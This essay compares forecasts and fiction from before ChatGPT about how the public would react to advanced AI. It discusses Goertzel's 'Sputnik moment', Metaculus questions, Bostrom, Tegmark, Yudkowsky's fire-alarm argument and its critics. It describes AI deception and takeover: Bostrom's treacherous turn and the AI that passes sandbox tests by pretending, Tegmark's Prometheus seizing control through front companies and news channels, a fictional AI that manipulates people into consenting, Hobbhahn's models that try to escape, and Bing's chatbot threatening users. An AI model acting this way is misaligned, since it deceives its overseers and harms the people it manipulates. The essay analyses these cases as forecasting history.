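Both things happened after ChatGPT, though mostly to different people. The public grew more worried, while in January 2023, less than two months after the launch, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI that the press reported as $10 billion. Goertzel was also right that computer science would pull ahead of brain simulation. But he had the order of events partly backwards. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of the company, and OpenAI could hardly have trained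 the model behind ChatGPT without money on that scale. Private investors needed much less convincing than he thought. When the large investments came, they went to large language models, not to designs like OpenCog.

The five points fit Goertzel less well than de Garis, because he described a type of event and its effects without predicting that it would happen by any date. Goertzel and Pitt don't say which route they expect, so the demonstration could be a product, a contest or a laboratory result. They were right about speed, because they described a single event changing minds, and about breadth, because their definition requires the event to convince the public. They were partly right about risk concern. They wrote that science fiction films had lodged the dangers of AGI deep in the culture, and they expected "worried politicians" to seek agreements after the moment, but they didn't describe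 any fears among ordinary people that affected the outcome. They expected the investment to last but didn't discuss how long the public would stay interested.

### Why regulation would come too late

Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments could not effectively ban AGI research either before or after a Sputnik moment.

They reasoned that after the moment, some countries might ban the technology because of its risks, but others would press ahead because its benefits were now obvious. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, even for nuclear weapons and pollution, and this technology would already be in the middle of a breakthrough. Countries that kept going would gain an advantage with every month of talks. A ban would also be hard to police, because other countries can't detect programming from far away as they can a nuclear test. A widely broken ban might be worse than none, because it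 would shift the work to places where people cared less about safety.

They allowed one exception. If the moment turned out to be largely an illusion and technical obstacles then delayed full AGI, diplomats might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that a ban before the moment would fail for a different reason. Early AI products would already be useful and profitable, and nobody could say where ordinary software ended and dangerous AGI began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to agree on tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. The robot is the product that de Garis expected to start a panic, and the search interface is close to what ChatGPT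 turned out to be. Goertzel and Pitt chose both as examples of technology so ordinary that banning it would sound strange.

Goertzel and Pitt's argument relies on the assumption that once people saw what the technology could do, its value would be too obvious for a ban to succeed. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, YouGov found support for a six-month pause, which suggests that seeing the technology had not made most people unwilling to restrict it. But supporting a pause in a poll takes little commitment, and hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem, so politicians had little to fear from ignoring the result. Goertzel and Pitt may therefore have been right that restrictions would be slow to come, even though they misjudged what people would want.

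Because a Sputnik moment would leave too little time for careful thought, they urged researchers to develop AGI and a theory of its ethics together. They wanted this done soon, before computing infrastructure became so plentiful that people with no interest in ethics could build AGI first by brute force.

### AlphaGo, a Sputnik moment without a chatbot

A forecaster in 2021 who wanted a base rate for Sputnik moments in AI could look at a few cases. LessWrong counts the IBM computer Deep Blue's victory over chess champion Garry Kasparov as one for narrow AI, which does a single task. The match was famous but did not start a lasting public debate about intelligent machines.

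The better precedent is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, wrote in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that more than 280 million people in China watched the match, and he called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. In May 2017 the program won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

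Kai-Fu Lee's label fits the history of the real Sputnik better than it fits Goertzel's definition. A foreign company had won at a game that began in China, and the most visible response came from the Chinese state. AlphaGo was probably only one cause of that response, since the White House had published its own plan for AI research in October 2016 and Chinese officials had good reason to read it. AlphaGo also could only play Go, so it did not make human-level AGI evident to anyone who understood how it worked.

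If Lee's figure is right, more people in China watched AlphaGo than used ChatGPT anywhere in its first two months, even on the highest estimate. A striking AI achievement could therefore draw mass attention years before ChatGPT. That attention didn't lead to mass use, because viewers had nothing to try after the match. There is also little sign that it changed how Americans saw AI. Monmouth University found almost the same share expecting more harm than good in 2015, before both matches, as in January 2023, after them. AlphaGo may have contributed to the rise in fear for humanity's survival between those polls, but nobody measured opinion often enough to tell.

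AlphaGo was a poor guide to how the public would react to ChatGPT, because it had no equivalent of a text box that anyone could type into. A forecaster who reasoned from AlphaGo would reasonably have expected the next breakthrough to excite investors and officials but leave the public with just the memory of a good contest.

### A question about 2050

The idea became a forecasting question on Metaculus on 20 May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. *Will there be an AI Sputnik moment before 2050?* (Barnett, 2021) was still open in November 2025, when its 156 forecasters put the chance at 95%.

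Forecasters could be so sure of a Sputnik moment without thinking that ChatGPT had been one partly because of how such questions close. This one could resolve as "yes" as soon as an event met its conditions, but as "no" only at the deadline, 1 January 2050. It was still open, so Metaculus had not accepted ChatGPT, or anything else since 2021, as a Sputnik moment. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that something would qualify in the 24 years that remained.

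A 95% chance of a Sputnik moment within 24 years is a less urgent forecast than it sounds. If the chance p is the same each year, then (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p is about 12%. At that rate, the probability of three years in a row without a Sputnik moment is roughly two in three.

Why ChatGPT fell short depends on the definition of a "Sputnik" moment. By Goertzel and Pitt's definition, it had to persuade the public that human-level AGI was close, but many people who tried it in 2022 saw a clever writing tool that made mistakes. A definition based on the space race would require a huge government programme. In November 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a median date of 22 November 2027 for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI". The term usually refers to a rival country catching up. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1, a model from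 the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment", but that didn't close the Sputnik question either.

The 95% forecast can't count as foresight about ChatGPT, because it was made three years after the release. Even an equally high forecast from 2021 would deserve little credit for predicting the timing. The question covered more than 28 years, so a forecaster could be nearly certain of a "yes" and have no idea whether the public would wake up in 2022 or in 2049.

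## Five stories compared: who meets the AI first

Goertzel could define a Sputnik moment without deciding whether it would come from a shop, a contest or a laboratory, but a storyteller has to choose who meets the AI first. In three detailed stories written before ChatGPT, that person is an ordinary customer. These are a 1946 magazine story about household terminals, a 2012 online novella about a computer game, and a 2013 film about a talking operating system. In two others, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, a closed group of developers has the advanced AI, and the public sees only simpler machines or the goods the AI produces.

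### A terminal in every home

In *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard, linked to a huge store of recorded knowledge called the tank. People use their logics to watch programmes, make video calls, check share prices and do the children's homework. Filters called censor circuits block improper questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service." The narrator repairs logics for a living.

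In "A Logic Named Joe", a manufacturing fault too small to measure gives one logic, the story's term for a home computer, a will of its own. The narrator later calls it Joe. An ordinary family gets Joe on a Saturday night. On Sunday afternoon, while the family is out, Joe rearranges the tank, the central data store that logics share, disables its filters and puts an advertisement on everybody's screen. Logics had supplied facts until then, but now they will also tell people how to do whatever they want.

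A repairman jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife and gets a recipe for an undetectable poison. A drunk learns how to sober up in five minutes and gets rich from the formula. A fourteen-year-old builds a counterfeiting machine. Over the next 24 hours, there are 54 more robberies than usual, all expertly planned.

The service spreads within hours because nobody has to buy or install anything. On Monday morning, people who ask for the news get a full account of what others did with their logics on Sunday, which encourages them to try it too.

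Complaints come almost as quickly. The narrator's wife discovers that the logics will tell anyone her age, her debts and her husband's arrests, and she demands that he stop it. Then she hurries to look up a woman across the street while the service still works. Engineers at the tank struggle to block instructions for explosives and murder. When the narrator tells them to shut the tank down, one replies that it has done the computing for every business office for years and nobody remembers how to live without it.

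No movement forms against thinking machines, because only Leinster's narrator works out that a machine has started thinking. He replaces Joe with a normal logic and hides Joe in his cellar. He also jokes about the "ambitious robots you read about" that decide to wipe out humanity, whereas Joe only wants to be useful.

### A game and an operating system

"Friendship Is Optimal", by a writer known as Iceman, begins with a toy company that wants to make money from adult fans of its cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes' fan-written summary, *Friendship is Optimal*, the company commissions an online game from a studio whose head, Hanna, is a leading AI expert. She builds an AI to run the game, gives it the form of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and sets it the single goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI plays every character the players meet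 and improvises the dialogue. Many players don't realise at first that they are talking to an AI.

The game comes out in 2011. The AI then invents a process that moves a human mind into the game permanently and destroys the body. It needs consent but accepts any spoken or written yes, so it gets one reluctant man drunk and exploits a student's loneliness. Many of the early emigrants are terminally ill. As people with essential but unpleasant jobs leave too, life outside gets worse, which gives others more reason to go. Most of humanity emigrates, and the species is extinct a few decades later.

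In TV Tropes' summary, opposition to the AI is scattered. An enraged restaurant owner smashes a pony statue with a frying pan, suicide bombers fail to stop the emigration centres in Afghanistan, and the last man on Earth refuses to upload until he dies. The AI also persuades programmers who could build a rival to emigrate, which removes many of the people best able to explain the danger to everyone else, and it deletes copies of Hanna's research from the web.

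Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, and the fans find it "rather prophetic" now that governments are considering regulation. That description fits Iceman's reason for writing the story, but not the plot, in which nearly everyone signs up.

In *Her* (Jonze, 2011), the screenplay for the 2013 film, the AI is sold more openly. Theodore, the hero, dictates love letters for strangers for a living. He sees advertisements for a new operating system, quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction as "not just an operating system, it's a consciousness", and gets one. Writer's Digest's *Putting the Heart in Science Fiction* describes it as the first artificially intelligent operating system, so this kind of AI is new to Theodore and his neighbours. His copy calls itself Samantha, and he falls in love with it.

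Within months this has become fairly normal. Theodore's friend Amy has grown close to her own operating system, and strangers walk past talking happily to theirs. Samantha admits to talking with 8,316 other people and being in love with 641 of them. In the synopsis by Queen Mary University of London, a couple on a double date treat Samantha as a friend, while Theodore's former wife, Catherine, is angry to learn that he is dating software. Her complaint is that Theodore can't cope with real emotions.

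Nobody in *Her* fears for their job, even though Samantha edits Theodore's letters and sends them to a publisher. Nobody fears a takeover either. At the end, all the operating systems leave to explore higher forms of consciousness, and their owners are heartbroken.

### Bostrom's growing trust

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book of argument, but its eighth chapter, which asks whether doom is the default outcome, includes a short story. The chapter also introduces the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour is how it gets released, and acts on those goals once it is too strong to stop. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, called the chapter the most important in the book and predicted that critics would attack some of its reasoning.

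The story explains how a society could let this happen while aware of the risks. Over years and decades, AI comes to operate trains, cars, industrial and household robots, and military vehicles. It mostly works well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' judgement. In the public debate that follows, some people want tighter regulation and others want smarter systems that would make fewer mistakes. Bostrom also includes doomsayers, whose voices he calls shrill.

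Development continues because the industry has momentum. Smarter cars have fewer accidents, and military robots with better aim kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and the statistics support this.

Meanwhile, a group of researchers gets close to general AI and tests it in a "sandbox", a sealed environment where it can do no harm. Bostrom lists the obstacles facing anyone who still objects. Earlier alarms have proved false, and the safety record keeps improving. Countries depend on the industry for their wealth and defence, and eminent scientists have built careers on it. The researchers have an exciting new technique and don't intend to abandon decades of work just before it pays off. They also perform safety rituals that make them look responsible without slowing them down. Finally, the AI passes every test, so they let it out.

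In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". All the reassuring evidence comes from machines too weak to gain anything by deceiving people, so we can infer little from it about machines that could. The sandbox doesn't help much either. Suppose the researchers think a friendly AI and a hostile one are equally likely, and that a friendly AI would certainly pass the tests while a hostile one clever enough to pretend would pass 99 times in 100. After a pass, the probability that the AI is friendly is 1 / (1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%, barely higher than the 50% they started with.

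The story has so far been less accurate about public opinion. American adults were as concerned about AI in 2026 as in 2023, although the systems had become far more capable. Concern fell among those aged 50 to 64, as Bostrom's mechanism would suggest, but rose among the youngest adults. This may be partly because he had physical machines in mind. The public can follow the safety of self-driving vehicles through a simple measure, crashes per million miles, but there is no equivalent for chatbots.

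Bostrom also misjudged who would give the warnings. His doomsayers are marginal figures with a record of being wrong, and prestigious scientists and a powerful industry oppose them. In 2023 the most prominent warnings came from Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies. Bostrom was closer to right about what would follow, since the companies kept building more powerful systems after signing the extinction statement. His story covers decades, so the trust he described could still develop.

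### Tegmark's hidden team

Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company. The team is secretly close to building general AI, and their colleagues regard them as likeable dreamers. Their AI, Prometheus, is especially good at designing AI systems, so it quickly improves itself. The Omegas keep it disconnected from the internet because they fear losing control of it.

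Tegmark's Omegas earn their first money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people to do small tasks online. Prometheus does the tasks, and the customers don't know it's a machine. The Omegas also consider selling computer games, which is how Iceman's AI reaches the world. They reject this as too dangerous, because a game's code would run on the players' own machines and might give Prometheus a way to escape. They choose animated films and series instead, since a video file seems safer.

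Front companies then sell Prometheus's inventions around the world. They win goodwill by spending much of their profit on community projects, which often hire people who lost their jobs to the new competition. The Omegas build news channels that viewers come to trust, use them to shift elections, and end up in control of the world.

Ordinary people watch Prometheus's films and buy its products without knowing that the AI exists, so they cannot warn each other about it. The only people who can worry about it are the Omegas, who want to contain it and keep it for themselves. Tegmark did not expect or want a real AI to have so few critics. He had helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023, and he offered the Omegas' story as one of several possible futures.

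A closed group always meets an AI first, because somebody has to build it. OpenAI's staff had the model underlying ChatGPT for months before the public did. But OpenAI then let everyone try its chatbot, whereas the Omegas used their lead to take over the world.

### Scores for the five stories

| Story | Route | Speed | Breadth | Risk concern | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe" | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial | Miss |
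| "Friendship Is Optimal" | Partial | Partial | Hit | Partial | Hit |
| *Her* | Hit | Hit | Hit | Silent | Silent |
| *Superintelligence* | Miss | Miss | Hit | Partial | Partial |
| *Life 3.0* | Miss | Silent | Miss | Miss | Silent |

Several of these scores are debatable. Leinster was right that use could spread almost at once, but the backlash in his story begins the next day, while concern in the United States took months to rise. His characters worry about privacy and crime, which were real concerns in 2023, but they don't suspect that there is an AI. He misses on persistence because the service disappears and life returns to normal when Joe is unplugged.

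Iceman's story is rated partial on route because even a popular game is a narrower product than a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. On speed, the story takes a year or two to go from a successful game to people abandoning their bodies. Some characters attack the AI's centres, but too few to resemble a country where half the adults are uneasy about AI.

*Her* gives no evidence about risk concern, because Jonze shows a small circle of friends who could be calm while the wider public worried. It also gives no evidence about persistence, because the film ends on the night the operating systems leave.

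De Garis gets a partial on route because he expected household robots to become the advanced AI. Bostrom's story also has household robots, but it gets no partial because the general system stays in a laboratory until its release. The public debate in Bostrom's story lasts for years, though the worried side keeps losing ground. In Tegmark's story, the public never knowingly meets the AI, so there is no public reaction whose speed or length can be judged.

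### Whether the novelists foresaw ChatGPT

In the table, customers meet the AI first in all three works written mainly as fiction and in neither of the two by academics. This might suggest that storytellers understood the public better than analysts did, but it doesn't prove it.

But the needs of each plot or argument can explain who meets the AI first, without any foresight by the writer. Characters who need to talk to the machine can't do so if it is locked in a laboratory they have never heard of. Jonze could not have written Theodore's romance with Samantha unless Theodore could talk to her. Leinster was writing a farce about a married man whose former girlfriend tracks him down, so both of them needed a terminal. Bostrom and Tegmark needed to keep the AI away from the public. Bostrom's treacherous turn works only if the decisive tests take place where the AI can fool the testers, and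 the plan of Tegmark's Omegas works only if nobody else knows about it.

The choice of stories is also a problem, because anyone who looks for anticipations of ChatGPT today will find the stories that resemble it and pass over the rest. If writers had published 1,000 stories about intelligent machines, and each had a 2% chance of putting the machine in a popular consumer product, about 20 would do so by luck. A reader who saw only those 20 would think the writers far-sighted.

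Most of the famous examples don't resemble ChatGPT. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spacecraft with a tiny crew. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is a military system. In *Ex Machina*, which came out within about a year of *Her*, a rich inventor tests his robot on a remote estate with one invited guest. In a review of the 1946 story *A Logic Named Joe*, Franson recalls reading several times, sometimes from well-known science fiction writers, that science fiction had failed to predict the personal computer and the web. He disagreed, but he had not thought of the 1946 story until a friend reminded him of it. If science fiction had commonly predicted AI in the home, its own writers would not have believed that it missed the personal computer and the web.

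The Computer History Museum calls such successes "lucky guesses" and notes that few writers were trying to predict anything. It adds that Leinster probably had little first-hand knowledge of computing and that the relays in his machines would have been far too slow. But it considers the story exceptional for how well he understood people's behavior around machines.

That praise seems fair. Unlike *Her*, Leinster's story gives a cause for the spread that turned out to matter. The logics were already in people's homes, so a new ability could reach everyone without a sale or a delivery. ChatGPT spread quickly for much the same reason, since anyone with a web browser could open it. Leinster also saw that people would immediately ask for what the filters were meant to block. He was wrong about accuracy, though, since his logics can't make mistakes and ChatGPT was well known for making them.

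ChatGPT may resemble *Her* partly because the film influenced the people who built it. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a more expressive voice for ChatGPT, Altman posted "her". Such influence can't explain ChatGPT's sudden popularity in 2022, but it is a reason to give Jonze less credit for later similarities.

The division between novelists and analysts is blurry. Iceman belonged to the same circle of people worried about AI as many of the analysts. In the launch notice for "Friendship Is Optimal", Iceman thanks LessWrong's readers for helping to edit the story, and the site also lists Iceman's later post *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016). Tegmark wrote fiction when he wrote about the Omegas, and his secret team resembles the small group in a basement that Yudkowsky had pictured. Iceman and Tegmark wanted to illustrate different kinds of danger. Iceman's AI needs customers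 because it gets its way by giving people what they want, while the Omegas need secrecy because they rely on surprise.

The three customer stories are also weakest on how a whole society responds. Their characters complain to a husband, quarrel with a former wife or swing a frying pan, but none of the stories has anything like the open letter of March 2023, Italy's action against OpenAI or the writers' strike. Leinster's story comes closest to the mixed feelings that pollsters later found, with a wife who wants the service stopped but can't resist using it first. Only Bostrom describes a public argument over whether to regulate AI, and the people who want more caution lose that argument because of the accident statistics.

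## Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm

In Bostrom's story, the public argues about AI, and the people who want more caution lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that progress would change enough minds to start such an argument. In 2014 he predicted that society would treat each new advance as one more press release. In 2017 he argued that nothing short of AGI would make it common knowledge that the time to act had come.

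The reaction to ChatGPT contradicted most of the 2014 projection within a year. The 2017 claim, which people often treat as the same prediction, still has defenders. The best evidence on it comes from 2026, when staff and chief executives of leading AI companies began to ask for a slowdown.

### One more press release

Yudkowsky distrusted any forecast in which some future event makes everybody agree with the forecaster, such as the hope that people would take AI safety seriously once AI became sophisticated enough. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, quoted this objection in *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014).

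Yudkowsky's alternative was that society would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and old news, such as the victories of IBM's computers Deep Blue at chess and Watson on a quiz show. The people who talked about robot overlords would keep doing so, and others would still think humans were special. People would worry about jobs as much as they did in 2014, or in 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about the subject, and would use that worry to argue for policies they already favoured. The same "tiny segment" would care about making AI safe. Any scientists who did come to expect superintelligence would handle the idea no better than those who already expected it, among whom he named de Garis and Goertzel.

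Muehlhauser expected more from elites. He thought policymakers and research funders would begin to respond once enough prestigious scientists said that AI might be two to six decades away, just as they had begun to respond to global warming in the late 1980s. He thought elites in 2014 were about as aware of AI risk as they had been of global warming in the early 1980s, and he expected awareness of AI risk to spread more slowly. On that schedule governments should have started to act sometime after 2020, and the British government held its summit on AI safety in November 2023. He also expected the response to fall short, because AGI lends itself to arms races and leaders would fail to coordinate well enough even though they knew it was coming. He wrote "I dunno" about the public, and guessed that people would believe random things for random reasons.

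Some of his readers suggested what might alarm the public. One thought AI could become the next big scare, but only once it had a body. This reader expected a fleet of autonomous quadcopters to frighten people because it would seem alive, whereas a smarter "talking box" would strike them as a harmless curiosity. The reader added that the film *Her* would have felt very different if its operating systems had had bodies. Another expected fear to follow some equivalent of Chernobyl, perhaps a terrible accident with self-driving cars. A third expected self-driving trucks to put millions of drivers out of work over five to ten years.

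The talking box got people's attention. Concern rose in 2023, before robots had entered many homes and without any accident on that scale. The reader's mistake is understandable, because the talking machines of 2014 either performed on television or answered a narrow range of requests. Nobody had yet used one for tasks as varied as writing a wedding speech and explaining a tax form.

Another reader predicted that if Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and a few of their peers became convinced that everything they cared about would be destroyed without some policy, they would very probably get it enacted. Musk and the other signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause, but none followed.

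### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even after the smoke made them cough.

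If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation was pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while glancing at the others. Everyone sees that the others are calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. He thought people in this state believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about looking foolish.

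Yudkowsky concluded from this that a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But people who hear it know that the others hear it too and that nobody will laugh at them for leaving. A fire alarm for AGI would be an event that similarly let people act on AI risk without fear of being laughed at.

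### Why he expected no alarm

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why people should not wait for such an event. The first was that inventions look distant even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the work would have had even less warning, because the most knowledgeable people in a field determine when a breakthrough comes, and everyone else judges by what they know.

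He also doubted that experts who called AGI remote based their dates on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the best result was then between 50 and 60%. Within months, a program reached about 70%. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, who gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When asked about every occupation instead, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, they gave even odds at 121 years.

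People could also dispute any particular sign. AI's first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Sceptics can make the same argument about every advance, and they will sometimes be right.

Finally, Yudkowsky listed three signs, any of which he thought would convince researchers that AGI was near: they could see how to build it with their current tools, their work no longer felt difficult, or an AI impressed them with how smart it was in ways that still felt magical, as in conversation. He thought all three would come too late. Somebody who can see how to build AGI has almost built it. Companies pay researchers to do whatever is hard at the time, so the work never feels easy. A machine that seemed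 truly smart in conversation would, in his view, already be AGI.

The reaction to ChatGPT counts against that last step. The chatbot's conversation impressed the public despite its errors, so AI could talk fluently well before it was generally competent. Most researchers weren't impressed in the sense Yudkowsky meant, though, because they knew the technology and saw no breakthrough in it.

Yudkowsky concluded, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." He allowed that very late in the process the signs might become so blatant that people could respectably say AGI was ten years off. Even then, he expected people to object that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation, and he expected the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against worrying about extinction. He also thought the public might panic, but that any panic would be a coincidence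 based on terrible reasoning, triggered by a Hollywood film and focused on relatively trivial dangers.

### Grace and the gradual growth of concern

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but disputed that they need an alarm to overcome it, or that fire alarms work that way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting among actors stayed put while a real fire alarm rang. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thought that people leave buildings when an alarm rings mostly because it wakes them, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority insists.

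Her larger point was that people began to act on damage to the ozone layer and the risks of recombinant DNA without any single moment that freed everyone from embarrassment at once. A few people worried early and put up with looking silly, others investigated, and each person who spoke up made it easier for the next. In Yudkowsky's model the uncertainty stays roughly constant until AGI arrives, while in hers evidence and discussion keep developing, and observers discourage each other from acting but don't prevent it.

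One of Grace's remarks was more accurate than most forecasts, though she didn't predict how the public would react to a chatbot. She wrote that a change in the social situation is more likely than any technical result to make a worry respectable. Her example was the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI was a problem. She considered this more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because somebody else takes responsibility for judging the danger. The rise in American concern two years later fits her account, since it probably came with the experts' warnings and not with the chatbot's launch.

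Her description of gradual escalation fits the public less well, because concern among American adults jumped once and has been flat for three years. The description fits people inside the AI companies better.

### McCluskey's list of possible alarms

Later in 2021 Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, listed ways people might notice, or fail to notice, that AI was transforming the world. By his definition, an alarm had to make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, whose 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* had introduced many readers to AI safety. McCluskey called his probabilities for these scenarios guesses that he did not plan to defend. They add up to more than 100% because several scenarios could happen together.

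| Scenario | Chance of an alarm | Chance of some other result |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or AI employees conspicuously misbehave | 30% | 30%: publicity but no clear alarm |
| Venture capitalists put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15%: false alarm |
| An AI company spends around $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% | 10%: false alarm |
| Leading experts gradually come to agree about the risk | 15% | – |
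| Malicious software rewrites itself and spreads | 10% | 60%: serious damage, but the alarm isn't about AI |
| Military leaders start an arms race | 8% | – |
| Progress is so uneven that nobody knows whether to worry | – | 15%: massive confusion |
| A chatbot passes a strict Turing test | – | 5%: people conclude that AI is safe |

He also gave a 15% chance that an alarm would come some other way, and a 25% chance that there would be neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what had prevented one. By his estimates, self-rewriting software had a 70% chance of causing serious trouble, but that trouble had only a one-in-seven chance of alarming researchers about AI.

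The last entry on McCluskey's list, the "snooze button edition" of the Turing test, is the closest to ChatGPT. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. In his scenario, a future model called GPT-7 fools skilled judges, or gets remote jobs at leading technology companies but rarely keeps them for more than a few weeks. Because it can't do anything dangerous, people take its success as proof that AI is safe. McCluskey saw that a chatbot could be both impressive and harmless, but he expected this to reassure people. Americans instead became more worried while chatbots were still making elementary mistakes.

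No entry on the list describes millions of ordinary people starting to use a chatbot. Consumer products appear only as sources of scandal, such as a shopping assistant that buys too much junk food and a self-driving car that avoids streets with doughnut shops. This is partly because he defined the alarm as one among researchers, which doesn't require the public to notice. The spring of 2023 was not an alarm by that definition. Hinton had become more worried than Christian, but LeCun and many others dismissed the fear of extinction, and far fewer than 90% of researchers in the field had changed their tone.

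### Barnett's case against inattentive humanity

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about a Sputnik moment, argued that events had refuted what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Many stories about AI risk assume that society will either miss the danger until it is too late or do little about it.

Barnett thought the assumption came from a particular picture of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team that takes a few new insights into a basement and builds an AI that can reprogram itself and becomes vastly more intelligent within weeks or hours. If AI has no visible effects until its last few days as a research project, the public has nothing to react to. Barnett read the fire alarm essay as part of the same view, and he pointed out that AI was instead improving visibly, over years.

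His evidence was the news of 2023, including the pause letter, the extinction statement, hearings in Congress, the British summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He also thought the timing suggested that language models had caused the reaction, rather than a campaign by people who had worried about AI for years. He expected regulation to tighten as systems improved, and gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

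His main example of the assumption was a story by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In it, someone uses an AI model to design a virus that kills about 1,000 people. Another model tries to found a cult that would free it, then tries to escape from its data centre. A medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit strangers for an unexplained experiment. People are concerned each time, but they forget the news as quickly as they would forget an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

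Hobbhahn published the story in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it can't count as a forecast made before the event. It suggests that expectations had changed little in those two weeks, even for someone who followed the field closely.

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written more generally about forecasters who imagine humanity sleepwalking into disaster, objected to the comparison with oil spills. People understand oil spills, he argued, so one spill may upset them but gives them no reason to expect a series of worse ones. He expected people to be much more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year, because they would have reason to expect worse to follow. Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened this point, and he was right, because people became concerned without any disaster. The events of 2023 couldn't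 show whether people would remember a disaster for longer than a few days.

Barnett's argument was weaker where he treated official activity as proof of lasting attention. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and AI remained a very minor issue for American voters.

### Attention without common knowledge

Some readers of arguments like Barnett's conceded that Yudkowsky had been wrong and an alarm had sounded. One added that the concern might last only about a year and leave people dismissing AI risk as an old problem from 2023. Later polls show that at least the concern has lasted. Defenders of the fire alarm essay have two better replies.

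Public attention doesn't create common knowledge, because millions of people can hear about the same incident without learning what the others made of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought the response showed why there will be no alarm. He wrote that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch.

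In *AI safety*, responding to the pause letter in 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson unintentionally gave some support to Yudkowsky's claim. He thought the most important next step was for people to spell out their fire alarms and red lines, and the response each should trigger. He would not have needed to ask for this if an alarm had already gone off and everyone knew what it meant.

The other reply is that development didn't stop. A fire alarm gets people out of the building, and after 2023 the companies trained much larger models. That is true, but it goes beyond Yudkowsky's claim, because he defined an alarm as something that would make action socially acceptable, and people who have permission to act can still find reasons not to. The events of 2026 make this difference important.

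### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the public before he changed his mind about fire alarms. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his March 2023 article for Time magazine, he said friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard AGI might cause extinction, they thought perhaps nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". The next day he told an interviewer that he had assumed a halt to AI had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. He thought a halt was worth calling for publicly, even though he still considered governments very unlikely to agree to it.

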